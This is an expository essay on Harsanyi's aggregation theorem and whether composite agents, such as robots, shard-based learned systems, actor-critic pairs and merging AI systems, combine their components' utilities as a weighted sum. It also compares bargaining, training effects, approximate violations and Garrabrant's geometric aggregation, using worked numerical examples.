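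The stronger Pareto conditions still restrict the signs of the weights. Semistrong Pareto requires all three to be at least zero. This excludes the robot that is satisfied by achieving either goal. Its utilities are (1, 1, 1, 0), so its w3 is −1. That robot prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and D, while the perfectionist component prefers the opposite and the other two components are indifferent. The original robot, with utilities (3, 2, 1, 0), has w3 = 0. It passes the semistrong condition but fails the strong one because it gives the perfectionist component no weight.

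Realistic agents face far more outcomes than they have components. With 1,001 outcomes and ten components, the whole's utility function consists of 1,001 numbers, and under the theorem ten weights and a constant determine all of them. This is a severe restriction if the list of components is fixed in advance.

If an observer may add components after watching the agent, the restriction disappears, because one extra component is always enough to satisfy the Pareto conditions. The both-or-nothing robot, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), violates Pareto indifference with respect to speed and tidiness. If we add a component whose utility is the remainder from Hänni's proof, (1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 1/4), which is higher for jobs that achieve both goals or neither, the robot's utility becomes −1/4 + u1/2 + u2/2 plus the new component's utility. The weights are all positive, so even strong Pareto holds. The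 claim that an agent respects its components' agreement can therefore be false only if something other than the agent's choices determines what its components are.

### When a group counts as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) start with the parts and ask when they form a single agent. They use a behavioural criterion, under which a group is an agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. Some philosophers hold that minds themselves consist of smaller agents, in which case no level of description is privileged.

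The prediction must also hold when someone intervenes on the members. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent with a utility function. They change something about the members in the detailed model and see what the group does. Then they translate the change into the simpler model and work out what the single agent would do. If the results match for every intervention that has a translation, the simpler model is a valid abstraction.

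This criterion can also be met trivially, because every action maximises a constant utility function. Describing a stone as an agent with such a function leads to no false predictions, but to no informative ones either. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group is not a non-trivial agent if nothing else in the model affects how its members behave.

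Their main example comes from reinforcement learning. The two components of an actor-critic system are an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic aims to keep its prediction error low. Neither component maximises the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the system as a whole is an agent that maximises it.

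This agent can violate Pareto indifference. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 5, and its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. Actual rewards of 4 and 6 both give an error of 1, so the critic is indifferent between them. The actor is also indifferent, because its utility is the predicted reward, which is 5 in both cases. But the whole agent prefers 6. The conflict disappears if we consider only outcomes in which the prediction is exact, since the actor's utility then equals the reward. Whether a group is one agent is therefore a separate question from whether its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

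A simulation of voting gives similar evidence. In it, a total of 1,000 citizens in five countries vote on how much pollution their own country should produce. The interventions change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network translates each change into a new utility function for the country, which is then used to predict its pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues compared the prediction errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution level that would occur without any intervention.

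Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95.0 per cent under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which chooses the level with the highest sum of reported utilities and uses payments to make honesty worthwhile. Each country then maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. With median voting, which chooses the median of the citizens' preferred levels, the error fell by 88.6 per cent. The median citizen can change from one situation to another, so the country need not maximise any fixed weighted sum, but it still behaves much like a single agent. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3 per cent higher than the baseline's. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a suitable translation for that rule. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic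 ones.

### A fact about choices

An agent that satisfies the theorem's premises chooses as if it added up its components' utilities, but it need not actually add them. The robot, for example, could look up the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 in a stored table and have no separate representation of speed or tidiness.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) claims that people act by completing patterns, without using a numerical reward or utility. A goal, together with memory and perception, leads to an action much as the beginning of a familiar phrase leads to its end. The paper argues that such a theory can explain all the data that utility-based theories traditionally explain, and that it is more parsimonious. If both kinds of theory fit the same data, a weighted sum that matches someone's choices is not evidence of a mechanism that computes it.

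The weights are also easy to misread because they depend on the components' arbitrary scales. Multiplying the speed component's utilities by ten cuts its weight from 2 to 0.2. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi later proposed choosing the individuals' scales so that all the weights are equal, and they object that nothing in the theorem justifies this choice. Doubling the speed component's utilities gives both of the robot's components a weight of 1, but the robot still prefers a fast, messy job to a slow, tidy one.

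It is more informative to multiply a component's weight by the difference in its utility between two outcomes. However we scale the components, changing a slow, messy job into a fast, messy one adds 2 to the robot's utility, and changing it into a slow, tidy one adds 1. We can check this ratio against the robot's choices, because the robot is indifferent between a sure slow, tidy job and an even chance of a fast, messy job or a slow, messy one. But the ratio applies only to these outcomes. If a slow job could leave the house spotless, which has a utility of 4 for the tidiness component, the robot would prefer that job to a fast, tidy one, although the weights are the same.

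Even the sign of a weight can mislead when the components' utilities are not affinely independent, as with the robot that has an approval component. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a weight can be negative even though strong Pareto holds.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning it shows how to describe certain preferences by a formula. He objected that the formula contains no independent measure of welfare, only utilities derived from choices between lotteries.

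In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), John Weymark added that even the sum is a matter of convention. We can replace each utility function with any increasing function of it, provided we adjust the formula. If we replace each of the robot's utilities x with 2 to the power x, speed becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), tidiness becomes (2, 1, 2, 1), and the whole becomes (8, 4, 2, 1), which is the square of speed multiplied by tidiness. The formula is now a product, but the robot has not changed. The new numbers are less convenient because averaging them gives wrong results for lotteries. A coin flip between 8 and 2 averages 5, although the robot finds it as good as the sure outcome with the value 4.

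Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection. In his view, Sen wanted to choose policies by adding up people's utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The objection assumes that "well-being" already had a precise scale, which Harsanyi's utilities might fail to match. Greaves argues that before decision theory the word probably did not pick out one of several possible scales, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using lotteries. Greaves concedes that the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark granted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept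 their solution.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by supplying the independent measure of welfare that he found lacking. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of people's welfare. At first, they assume only that each person's welfare and utility rank these outcomes in the same order. Their crucial assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

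Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the extended ranking, so a weighted sum of people's utilities must rank sure outcomes exactly as total welfare does. Suppose Ann gains one unit of welfare and Bob loses one. Total welfare stays the same, so the weighted sum of utilities must too, which means Ann's weighted gain in utility equals Bob's weighted loss. This holds whatever levels they start from, so a unit of welfare always corresponds to the same amount of weighted utility. Each person's welfare is therefore a positive multiple of that person's utility plus a constant. The full proof also requires that welfare vary continuously and that people's welfare levels can vary independently. Anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's objection, since people can still reject the axioms or the Pareto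 condition.

Sen's objection still applies within a single agent to claims about how much a component wants something, how satisfied it is or whether the whole treats it fairly, because utilities derived from lotteries do not settle any of these. Weymark's point also applies unchanged, but it concerns only the numbers. A robot that meets the premises with speed and tidiness as its components is indifferent between the coin flip over A and D and the coin flip over B and C, however we write the formula. Mongin and Pivato point out that the whole's trade-offs among some of its components do not depend on how well the others are doing, which is also true whatever numbers we choose.

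Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument can be used to test how components influence decisions. Suppose a planner ranks sure outcomes by adding up two shards' bids, and each shard's utility is the square root of its bid. Outcome X receives bids of 4 and 0, Y receives 0 and 4, and Z receives 1 and 1. X and Y have the same total, so by independence a coin flip between them is as good as X. Each shard has an expected utility of 1 from the coin flip and a utility of 1 from Z, so by Pareto indifference the coin flip is also as good as Z. X and Z should therefore be equally good, but the planner prefers X because its bids total 4 and Z's total 2. A planner that adds bids can meet Harsanyi's conditions here only if the bids rise in proportion to the shards' utilities. Whether bids in a trained system behave this way is an open question because, as LawrenceC notes, shard theory does not specify what form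 bids take or how they combine into an action.

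## Why the whole should respect its parts' agreement

A planner that adds up its shards' bids may fail Harsanyi's conditions, but that is a fault only if a composite agent has a reason to meet them. Societies have a moral reason to meet the Pareto condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe it as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that a prospect's value depends only on its value for each person. Harsanyi later called the condition the "individualism postulate" and meant it to rule out impersonal cultural values as well as the interests of a state. If every citizen is indifferent between two policies and the government still insists on one, the government must be serving something other than its citizens.

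This reason doesn't apply to an agent whose components have no well-being. A household robot wrongs nobody when it ignores the component that favors speed, so the requirement to respect the parts' agreement needs another justification. Perhaps the whole has no values beyond those of its parts. Or perhaps parts that bargain well would not pass up an option they all prefer, or training would remove any tendency to do so.

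### Values that only the whole has

Whether a whole has values of its own is a question of fact, and it may have them. Hänni considers this likely for the human mind. For example, one part of a person may want to work and another may want to play, with neither caring which comes first in the day. The person may still prefer to work first because she likes to think of her leisure as earned.

A whole can violate Pareto indifference even if it cares only about its components' goals. The both-or-nothing robot is indifferent between any two jobs that are equally fast and equally tidy, and violates the condition only when choosing between lotteries. *Harsanyi's trick* makes the same point about the traveller who cares only about distance and duration, since the traveller might value a long stay more the farther away it is.

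So the claim that nothing else matters supports Pareto indifference for sure outcomes, but the theorem needs it for lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several critics of Harsanyi who accept the condition for sure outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects. Extending it to lotteries requires adding that the whole does not care whether its components succeed together or separately, which comes close to assuming Pareto indifference for lotteries itself.

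One can reply to Hänni that a preference found only in the whole is another component. Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) treats a single person's values, such as her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, much as Harsanyi treats citizens. One commenter on that post argued that if a rule for combining values is not equivalent to a weighted sum, either the rule has added a new value or the observer has counted one value as two.

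Another commenter tested this reply with an example. An agent has one component that wants food and one that wants water, each up to 1,000 units. The agent survives for roughly as many days as it has units of the scarcer resource. It can take 100 units of each, or flip a coin for 1,000 units of one and none of the other. The coin flip gives each component 500 units on average instead of 100, so both prefer it. But an agent that flips the coin dies after about a day, when it could have lived for about 100 days.

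A third commenter gave the obvious answer, that survival belongs on the list of values. The forum writer Alex Mennen at first accepted the case as a genuine objection, but then argued that the Pareto condition makes sense for values that are independent of one another, which food and water are not, because both are means to survival.

If survival is added to the list of components, it gets weight 1 and everything else gets weight 0, because its utility function is the same as the whole's. This raises a familiar problem, which is that any agent can pass the test with a suitable extra component. A critic of Mennen's post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* noticed this, and Mennen agreed that being a weighted sum is not enough to rule out every bad way of combining preferences.

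Evidence other than the agent's choices might show which of the two lists is correct. If an animal has separate mechanisms for hunger and thirst but none that represents survival, the evidence favours the original list of two, and the animal is better off ignoring its components' agreement.

A different difficulty arises when one component's preferences concern another's welfare. Hänni sees reasons to accept the Pareto condition only when each member's preferences concern that member's own welfare. Mennen gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An egoist cares only about his own enjoyment, and an altruist cares equally about his own and the egoist's. If we add up their utilities, the egoist's enjoyment counts three times as much as the altruist's. Other positive weights change the ratio, but the egoist's enjoyment always counts for more.

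The same thing happens in a robot with one component that seeks speed and another that seeks the owner's approval, which depends equally on speed and tidiness. If both components have positive weights, speed always counts for more than tidiness. A designer who wants the robot to have the utility u1 + 2u2, in which tidiness counts twice as much as speed, must give approval a weight of 2 and speed a weight of −1. This robot satisfies Pareto indifference but not strong Pareto, and the designer's choice looks sensible.

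### Parts that bargain

Mennen's post defends the Pareto condition by showing what happens when it is violated. His example is an AI system that acts for many people. He assumes that the people and the system all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. By mixing in small chances of the options in that pair, he derives Pareto indifference, which implies that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's. A system that maximises the expectation of anything else will therefore sometimes choose what is worse for every member.

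The both-or-nothing robot makes such choices. A coin flip between A (fast and tidy) and D (slow and messy) gives it an expected utility of 0.5. A second lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of A, a 45 per cent chance of B (fast and messy) and a 45 per cent chance of C (slow and tidy). The chance of a fast job rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and so does the chance of a tidy one, so both components prefer the second lottery. The robot takes the coin flip, because its expected utility from the second lottery is only 0.1.

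In the discussion of the post, a critic objected that a possible bad choice may never arise. Mennen replied that one cannot rely on that. He also considered having the system follow its own utility function except when everyone agrees, but warned that it would then no longer satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

The patched robot's preferences form a cycle. Let X be the coin flip, Y the lottery that both components prefer to it, and Z a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of A, a 60 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of D. The robot prefers Y to X because its components agree. They disagree about Z, which offers a better chance of speed and a worse chance of tidiness than either X or Y. For comparisons with Z, the robot therefore uses its own utilities, which are 0.5 for X, 0.3 for Z and 0.1 for Y. As a result, it prefers X to Z, Z to Y and Y to X.

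Parts can do something about a shared loss if they can negotiate about the whole's policy. Hänni compares two policies that differ in a single choice. If one gives some part more and no part less, the part that gains has a reason to propose switching to it, and no part has a reason to object. Parts that can negotiate should therefore end up with a policy that respects their agreement.

If the parts also know how likely each choice is to arise, they can find further gains. A comment on Mennen's post illustrates this with an agent that always protects whichever component would do worse. Suppose there are three plans, worth 0, 1 and 4 to the work component and 4, 1 and 0 to the play component. The agent will have to choose either between the first two plans or between the last two, with equal probability. The protective agent takes the middle plan in both cases, so each component gets 1. An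 agent that adds up the utilities takes the first plan in one case and the last in the other, so each component can expect 2, and both would choose this agent in advance.

However, the agreement has to be binding, because once the choice between the first two plans arrives, the work component is about to get 0 and would prefer the middle plan. Bargaining therefore supports the Pareto condition only for components that can look ahead and make commitments. According to LawrenceC's account of shard theory, most shards carry out learned strategies without planning, so they could do neither.

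### One decision problem or all of them

Bargaining also leads to a weighted sum, by an argument that people often confuse with Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole already has a utility function and shows what form that function takes. A theorem that Nisan takes from an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong assumes only that the agent has several values and that its policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would satisfy one value more without satisfying another less.

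If an agent has two components, each available policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the components' expected utilities. The agent can also choose at random between two policies, which gives it every point on the straight line between them, so the points form a convex set. An efficient policy lies on the upper-right edge of this set. Every point on that edge has a supporting line, a straight line that touches the set there without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives a weight for each component, and no available policy has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities than the efficient one.

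In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem, the Polytope Lemma, for an agent that serves two principals. It states that a policy is efficient if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, for some pair of non-negative weights that sum to one.

The "if" half can fail when one weight is zero. Suppose an agent can give one component at most 10, and can give the other anything from 0 to 5 without reducing what the first gets. With weights of 1 and 0, every policy that gives the first component 10 maximises the weighted sum, but only the one that also gives the second component 5 is efficient. When a weight is zero, maximising the sum guarantees only weak efficiency, meaning that no other policy is better for every component.

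Positive weights guarantee efficiency, but *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that they can miss some efficient policies. Suppose the available points fill a quarter of a disc. The end of the arc, where one component gets the most possible and the other gets nothing, is efficient, but only the weights 1 and 0 select it. Che and colleagues show that a policy is efficient exactly when it survives a finite series of maximisations, each among the winners of the round before, with nonnegative weights in the earlier rounds and positive weights in the last. One round with positive weights is enough if the set of points is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Critch and Russell's set is a polytope, so requiring both weights to be positive makes their lemma correct.

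The supporting-line argument gives weights for a single decision problem, and they can change with the problem. Suppose a person's work and play components divide 100 free hours by Nash bargaining, a form of geometric aggregation that maximises the product of their gains. In winter each component gains 1 per hour, so the product is largest when each gets 50 hours. The supporting weights are 1:1, because moving an hour from one to the other leaves the plain sum unchanged. In summer an hour of play is worth 2, measured on the same scale. The product is again largest at 50 hours each, which gives work 50 and play 100. But moving an hour from play to work now adds 1 to work's gain and takes 2 from play's, so the supporting weights for work and play are 2:1.

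No fixed weights produce both decisions. With weights of 1:1, the person would spend every summer hour on play, and with weights of 2:1, every winter hour on work. The weights also don't explain the decisions. In winter, weights of 1:1 give every division of the hours the same sum, so the sum alone gives no reason to stop at 50.

A person who bargains season by season also misses a gain for both work and play. Suppose the free hours are equally likely to fall in winter or summer. An equal split in each season gives work an expected 50 and play an expected 75. Giving work all the hours in winter and 10 in summer raises these to 55 and 90. If the components had struck a single Nash bargain before they knew the season, they would have given winter to work and summer to play, for an expected 50 and 100. Fixed weights of 3:2 produce the same plan, since an hour of work is then worth 3 in both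 seasons, while an hour of play is worth 2 in winter and 4 in summer.

This is essentially how Nisan answered the objection that the weights vary. A person who can commit herself makes only one decision, which policy to follow for the rest of her life, and one set of weights fits it. Wei Dai and other commenters pointed out that the weights then depend on her beliefs about which situations will arise. In the example, a 90 per cent chance of winter gives weights of 1:1, and a 90 per cent chance of summer gives 2:1. Nisan conceded that it is unclear whether the person should use her current beliefs or her earlier ones.

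Wei Dai also doubted that the weights would be useful. Finding them may require first making the decision by another method, such as bargaining, and then there is little point in calculating a weighted sum that leads to the same decision. Efficiency in one problem therefore does not show that an agent has Harsanyi's fixed weights. To have fixed weights, the agent must have consistent preferences over all lotteries and respect its components' agreement about every one of them.

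### What training rewards

Bargaining leads an agent with far-sighted parts to take gains that benefit them all, but training may not do the same for a learned agent. Reinforcement learning rewards what the whole agent does, and the reward need not rise when every component gets more of what it wants. So although training tends to remove waste, it may leave an agent that passes up such gains.

Suppose a robot's owner rewards it only for jobs that are both fast and tidy. The reward is then 1 for that outcome and 0 for the other three, so a perfectly trained robot is the both-or-nothing robot. If earlier training has left it with one component for speed and another for tidiness, this new training teaches it to act against their agreement. Similarly, if an agent's reward depends on how long it survives, training teaches it to refuse the coin flip that its food and water components both favour.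 In both cases, training makes the agent violate its components' agreement by teaching it not to waste reward.

Training favours respecting the components' agreement when the reward is a positively weighted sum of their utilities, because any change that benefits them all then raises the reward. Training might also create this condition by reshaping the components until their preferences match what earns reward, but this isn't guaranteed.

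Even then, training acts only on the situations that occur in it. It may produce a policy that is efficient for those situations, and the supporting-line argument then gives weights for them. But Pareto indifference also covers lotteries the agent never encountered. An agent can respond perfectly to everything in its training and still prefer one of two unfamiliar lotteries even when all its components are indifferent between them.

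### How much small violations matter

A learned agent will probably respect its components' agreement only roughly, if at all. Even then, Nascimento's stability theorem shows that the whole's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the components' utilities. For Pareto indifference, ε is the largest difference between the whole's utilities for two lotteries between which every component is indifferent.

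Conversely, suppose the whole's utility is always within ε/2 of such a sum. If all the components are indifferent between two lotteries, the sum is the same for both, so the whole's utilities for them differ by at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

For the both-or-nothing robot, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 0), ε is 1/2, because two lotteries with the same chance of a fast job and the same chance of a tidy one can differ by at most 1/2 in their chance of A. A coin flip between A and D and a coin flip between B and C differ by exactly this much. By the theorem, some weighted sum must lie within 1/4 of the robot's utility. The sum from Hänni's proof, −1/4 + u1/2 + u2/2, is off by exactly 1/4 for every outcome.

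No weighted sum with weights of zero or more comes closer. Nascimento proves that, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation of semistrong Pareto, which for this robot is also 0.5. An experimenter who tests only some pairs of lotteries may miss the largest violation, but the distance is at least half of any violation they find.

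The bound also limits when the robot's preferences can differ from the ranking given by the weighted sum. If one option's sum is higher than another's by more than ε, the robot must prefer that option. Here A's sum exceeds D's by 1, which is more than 0.5, and the robot prefers A. B's sum exceeds D's by exactly 0.5, and the robot is indifferent between them.

ε is measured on the whole's own utility scale, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the range of that scale. The robot with utilities (4, 1, 1, 0), which gives a bonus when both goals succeed, has a largest violation of 1, twice that of the both-or-nothing robot. But its utilities range over 4 units instead of 1, so its violation is 25 per cent of the range, compared with 50 per cent for the both-or-nothing robot. Rescaling the components' utilities does not change ε.

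At the other extreme, a robot might care only whether speed and tidiness go together, with utilities (1, 0, 0, 1). Its largest violation is 1, the full range of its utility. The theorem still gives a weighted sum within 0.5 of these utilities, but the constant 1/2, with both weights at zero, is already that close. The result is informative only when ε is smaller than the range of the whole's utility.

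Allowing small violations makes the strict part of strong Pareto much weaker. A robot with the utility u1 ignores tidiness, so it fails strong Pareto. But it passes Nascimento's relaxed version for every ε above zero, because adding tidiness with a weight of ε would change its utility by at most ε. An observer who can establish only approximate agreement therefore cannot tell a component the agent ignores from one with a very small weight.

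Nascimento also considers a whole that follows its components only when each component favours an option by at least a margin set for that component. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the whole's utility is then a weighted sum of the components' utilities plus an error that varies by at most the weighted sum of the margins. For example, if the robot reliably follows its two components only when each gains at least 0.1, and their weights are 2 and 1, the error varies by at most 0.3. This could describe a learned agent that overlooks small shared gains but responds to large ones.

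## Whether the whole may prefer a compromise

If a whole respects its components' agreement, its utility is a weighted sum of their utilities only if its own preferences also satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Critics have objected to one of these axioms, independence, since the 1960s because it prevents the whole from preferring a compromise between its components to a complete victory for one of them.

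### Dividing a cake

In Ngo's 2025 example, two agents, Alice and Bob, want to merge into one. Each has a utility that is linear in cake, so ten cakes are worth ten times as much as one. If there are 100 cakes and Alice gets x of them, the merged agent's utility is w1x + w2(100 − x), where w1 and w2 are Alice's and Bob's weights. If one of them has a larger weight, every cake moved to that person raises the sum, so that person gets all 100. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same. Ngo thinks this case is no better than the others, since the slightest incentive can sway an indifferent agent. For example, if a baker offers one extra cake on condition that Alice gets all the cakes, the merged agent will accept and Bob will get nothing.

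Independence matters here even though the example contains no lotteries. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between 50 cakes for certain and a coin flip between 100 cakes and none, so by Pareto indifference the whole must be indifferent between the even split and a coin flip for all the cakes. If "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" are equally good for the whole, independence allows swapping one for the other inside the flip, so the flip is exactly as good as a sure "all to Alice". If one of them is better, independence makes the flip worse than that one. The even split therefore can't be better than both extremes, and a whole with these components that prefers sharing must violate either independence or Pareto indifference.

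### Diamond's coin flip

The economist Peter Diamond raised the same difficulty in 1967, using a lottery. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) gives a simple version with two people and two policies. The first policy gives one person utility 1 and the other 0, and the second reverses this. A utilitarian who weights both people equally is indifferent between the first policy and a fair lottery over the two. Diamond thought fairness favours the lottery.

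Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. Sen answered that he did not believe a higher standard of rationality meant accepting the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts the exchange and uses Harsanyi's phrase against him, because under his premises a society cannot be more cautious about risk than its members. For example, if a whole has only one component, and that component has positive weight, the whole must accept exactly the gambles that the component accepts.

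In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) offers a more recent defence of independence, using the example of an arbitrator awarding an indivisible item to one of two people. Peitler suspects that the coin flip appeals to us for reasons unrelated to the arbitrator's preferences over lotteries. The two people may care about the procedure, so that losing a public coin flip hurts less than being passed over. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it keeps a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. An arbitrator who satisfies the expected-utility axioms can accept all of these reasons, but cannot prefer a secret coin flip to both direct awards when the two people care only about the item.

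Inside a single agent, a coin flip may also be attractive because it gives the components terms they can all accept. In Wei Dai's example, two AI systems are considering merging. One succeeds if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A merged system that adds up their utilities with equal weights will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If both systems know in advance that paperclips are slightly easier, the staple system will refuse to merge on these terms, but it would accept a fair lottery between the two goals.

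A commenter replied that the two systems can toss the coin first and then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility. Either possible successor satisfies all the axioms, so the lottery is part of the negotiation and the whole never has to prefer one. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the components can agree to a coin flip without violating independence. Ngo worries that whichever system loses the toss will then have a strong incentive to break the deal.

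### Geometric aggregation

The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects independence and proposes a different way to combine utilities. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently an expected logarithm. Nash bargaining is one of them. For two components with weights a and 1 − a, and expected utilities U1 and U2, the whole chooses the lottery with the highest value of

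U1^a × U2^(1 − a).

With 100 cakes, the whole chooses Alice's share x to maximise x^a × (100 − x)^(1 − a), or equivalently its logarithm, a ln x + (1 − a) ln(100 − x). Giving Alice more cake raises the first term at the rate a/x and lowers the second at the rate (1 − a)/(100 − x). These rates are equal when x = 100a, so Alice gets 100a cakes and Bob gets 100(1 − a). With weights of 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, the split is 70 to 30, whereas maximising a weighted sum would give Alice all 100 cakes.

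With equal weights, the even split scores 50 and each extreme scores 0. A coin flip for all the cakes also scores 50, because each component's expected utility is 50. The coin flip is therefore better than either of two equally good extremes, which violates independence. This preference also violates betweenness, a weaker axiom under which a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. So a theory that relaxes independence but keeps betweenness would still rule out Diamond's preference.

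The other premises mostly hold. A geometric agent gives every lottery a score that varies continuously with the probabilities, so its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. The score depends only on the components' expected utilities, so Pareto indifference also holds. Strong Pareto fails when some component has an expected utility of zero. For example, giving Alice all 100 cakes and throwing them all away both score 0, although Alice would much rather have them.

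Peitler's test case relies on this zero. Suppose the arbitrator's randomising device destroys the item with probability c and otherwise awards it by a fair coin flip. Each person gets the item with probability (1 − c)/2. For any c below 1, the product of these chances is positive, while a direct award scores 0, so Nash bargaining favours the device even if it destroys the item 99 times in 100. Under a sum of utilities, a direct award scores 1 and the device scores 1 − c, so any chance of destruction makes the device worse. Anyone who likes Diamond's coin flip would presumably accept some risk of destroying the item for the sake of fairness, but not one this high.

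Geometric aggregation also needs a zero point for each utility. Multiplying Alice's utilities by ten multiplies every score by the same factor and changes no decision, so the whole does not have to compare the components' scales. But if Alice already has 50 cakes and her utility counts them, the whole with equal weights now maximises (x + 50)(100 − x), and Alice gets only 25 of the new cakes. A weighted sum, by contrast, depends on the scales but not on the zero points. Nash bargaining sets the zero at what each party would get without an agreement. That is often clear for a firm and a union, but much less clear for one person's wish to work and wish to play.

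Peitler avoids the preference for randomising by rescaling each party's utility so that failing to agree is worth 0 and the party's best option is worth 1, then adding the rescaled utilities. But if each party's utility is linear in its share of a cake, then, as in Ngo's third case, every efficient division has the same total, including the one that gives everything to Alice.

### Saving the world and playing video games

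Garrabrant applies geometric aggregation to a person who wants to save the world, with weight 2/3, and to play video games, with weight 1/3. The world-saving part initially proposes to take all the time because it has more weight. Nash bargaining over time instead gives it two thirds of the hours and leaves the rest for games.

The person then notices that effort matters more in some situations than in others. Garrabrant's model has five equally likely kinds of world, 1 to 5, and an hour of effort in world i does i times as much good as an hour in world 1. Let p1 to p5 be the shares of time the person spends on saving the world in each. Up to a constant factor, the world-saving part's utility is p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5, and the gaming part's utility is 5 minus the sum of the shares. The geometric optimum is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5. A weighted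 sum of the two utilities could give the same plan, because every efficient policy maximizes such a sum for some choice of weights.

Garrabrant thinks this plan exploits the wish to play. A person in world 5 who wants to play wants to do so there, and gets no comfort from the games he would have played in world 1. Garrabrant therefore replaces the gaming part with five parts, one for each world, each weighted 1/15. The best shares are now pi = (i − 1)/i, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Even in the world where effort counts most, the person spends a fifth of the time on games.

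Maximising the geometric average means maximising the product of fifteen numbers. Ten of them equal the world-saving utility p1 + 2p2 + 3p3 + 4p4 + 5p5, and the other five are 10i(1 − pi), one for each world i. The fifteen numbers always add up to 150. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, and these shares make every one of them 10.

Splitting the gaming part changed the decision, although the total weight of gaming stayed at 1/3. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because giving each of the five parts the old weight leaves the whole's utility unchanged. So the choices of a weighted-sum agent never favour one list of components over another, but those of a geometric agent with known weights can. For example, someone who plays for a fifth of the time in world 5 fits the list with five gaming parts and not the list with one. The drawback is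 that a designer must decide how finely to divide the components before the rule can give an answer.

### After the coin has landed

An agent that prefers a coin flip to either of its outcomes can want to flip again once the coin has landed. Suppose the 100 cakes have to go to one person, and each flip uses up one cake. The geometric agent flips, and Alice wins the remaining 99. Giving them to her scores 0, while another flip would give each person an even chance of 98 cakes and score 49. So the agent flips again, and keeps flipping until almost no cakes are left. If it foresees this, it can refuse to flip at all, but then it must settle for an extreme and give all 100 cakes to one person. Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the expected-utility axioms with money-pump arguments like this one, in which an agent whose preferences violate the axiom gives something up for nothing.

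Garrabrant replies that a rational agent can stick to an agreement that it made earlier, or even to one that it would have made. His example is a married couple whom he treats as a single agent. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. Suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 1, 3 and 6 to Bob and 2, 1 and 1 to Alice, and that the couple maximises the product of their expected utilities. If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston, which scores 3 against Atlanta's 2. With California in prospect, they compare two plans:

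- California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Atlanta: Bob expects 5 and Alice 1.2, so the product is 6.
- California if Bob gets the offer, otherwise Boston: Bob expects 5.4 and Alice 1, so the product is 5.4.

They choose the first plan because Bob does very well in the likely case, so Alice should have her way in the other. Garrabrant says that if the offer then falls through, they will decline to pay a little to switch to Boston, though a stranger might expect them to do so. They still take into account that they might have moved to California, and given that chance, Atlanta is fair.

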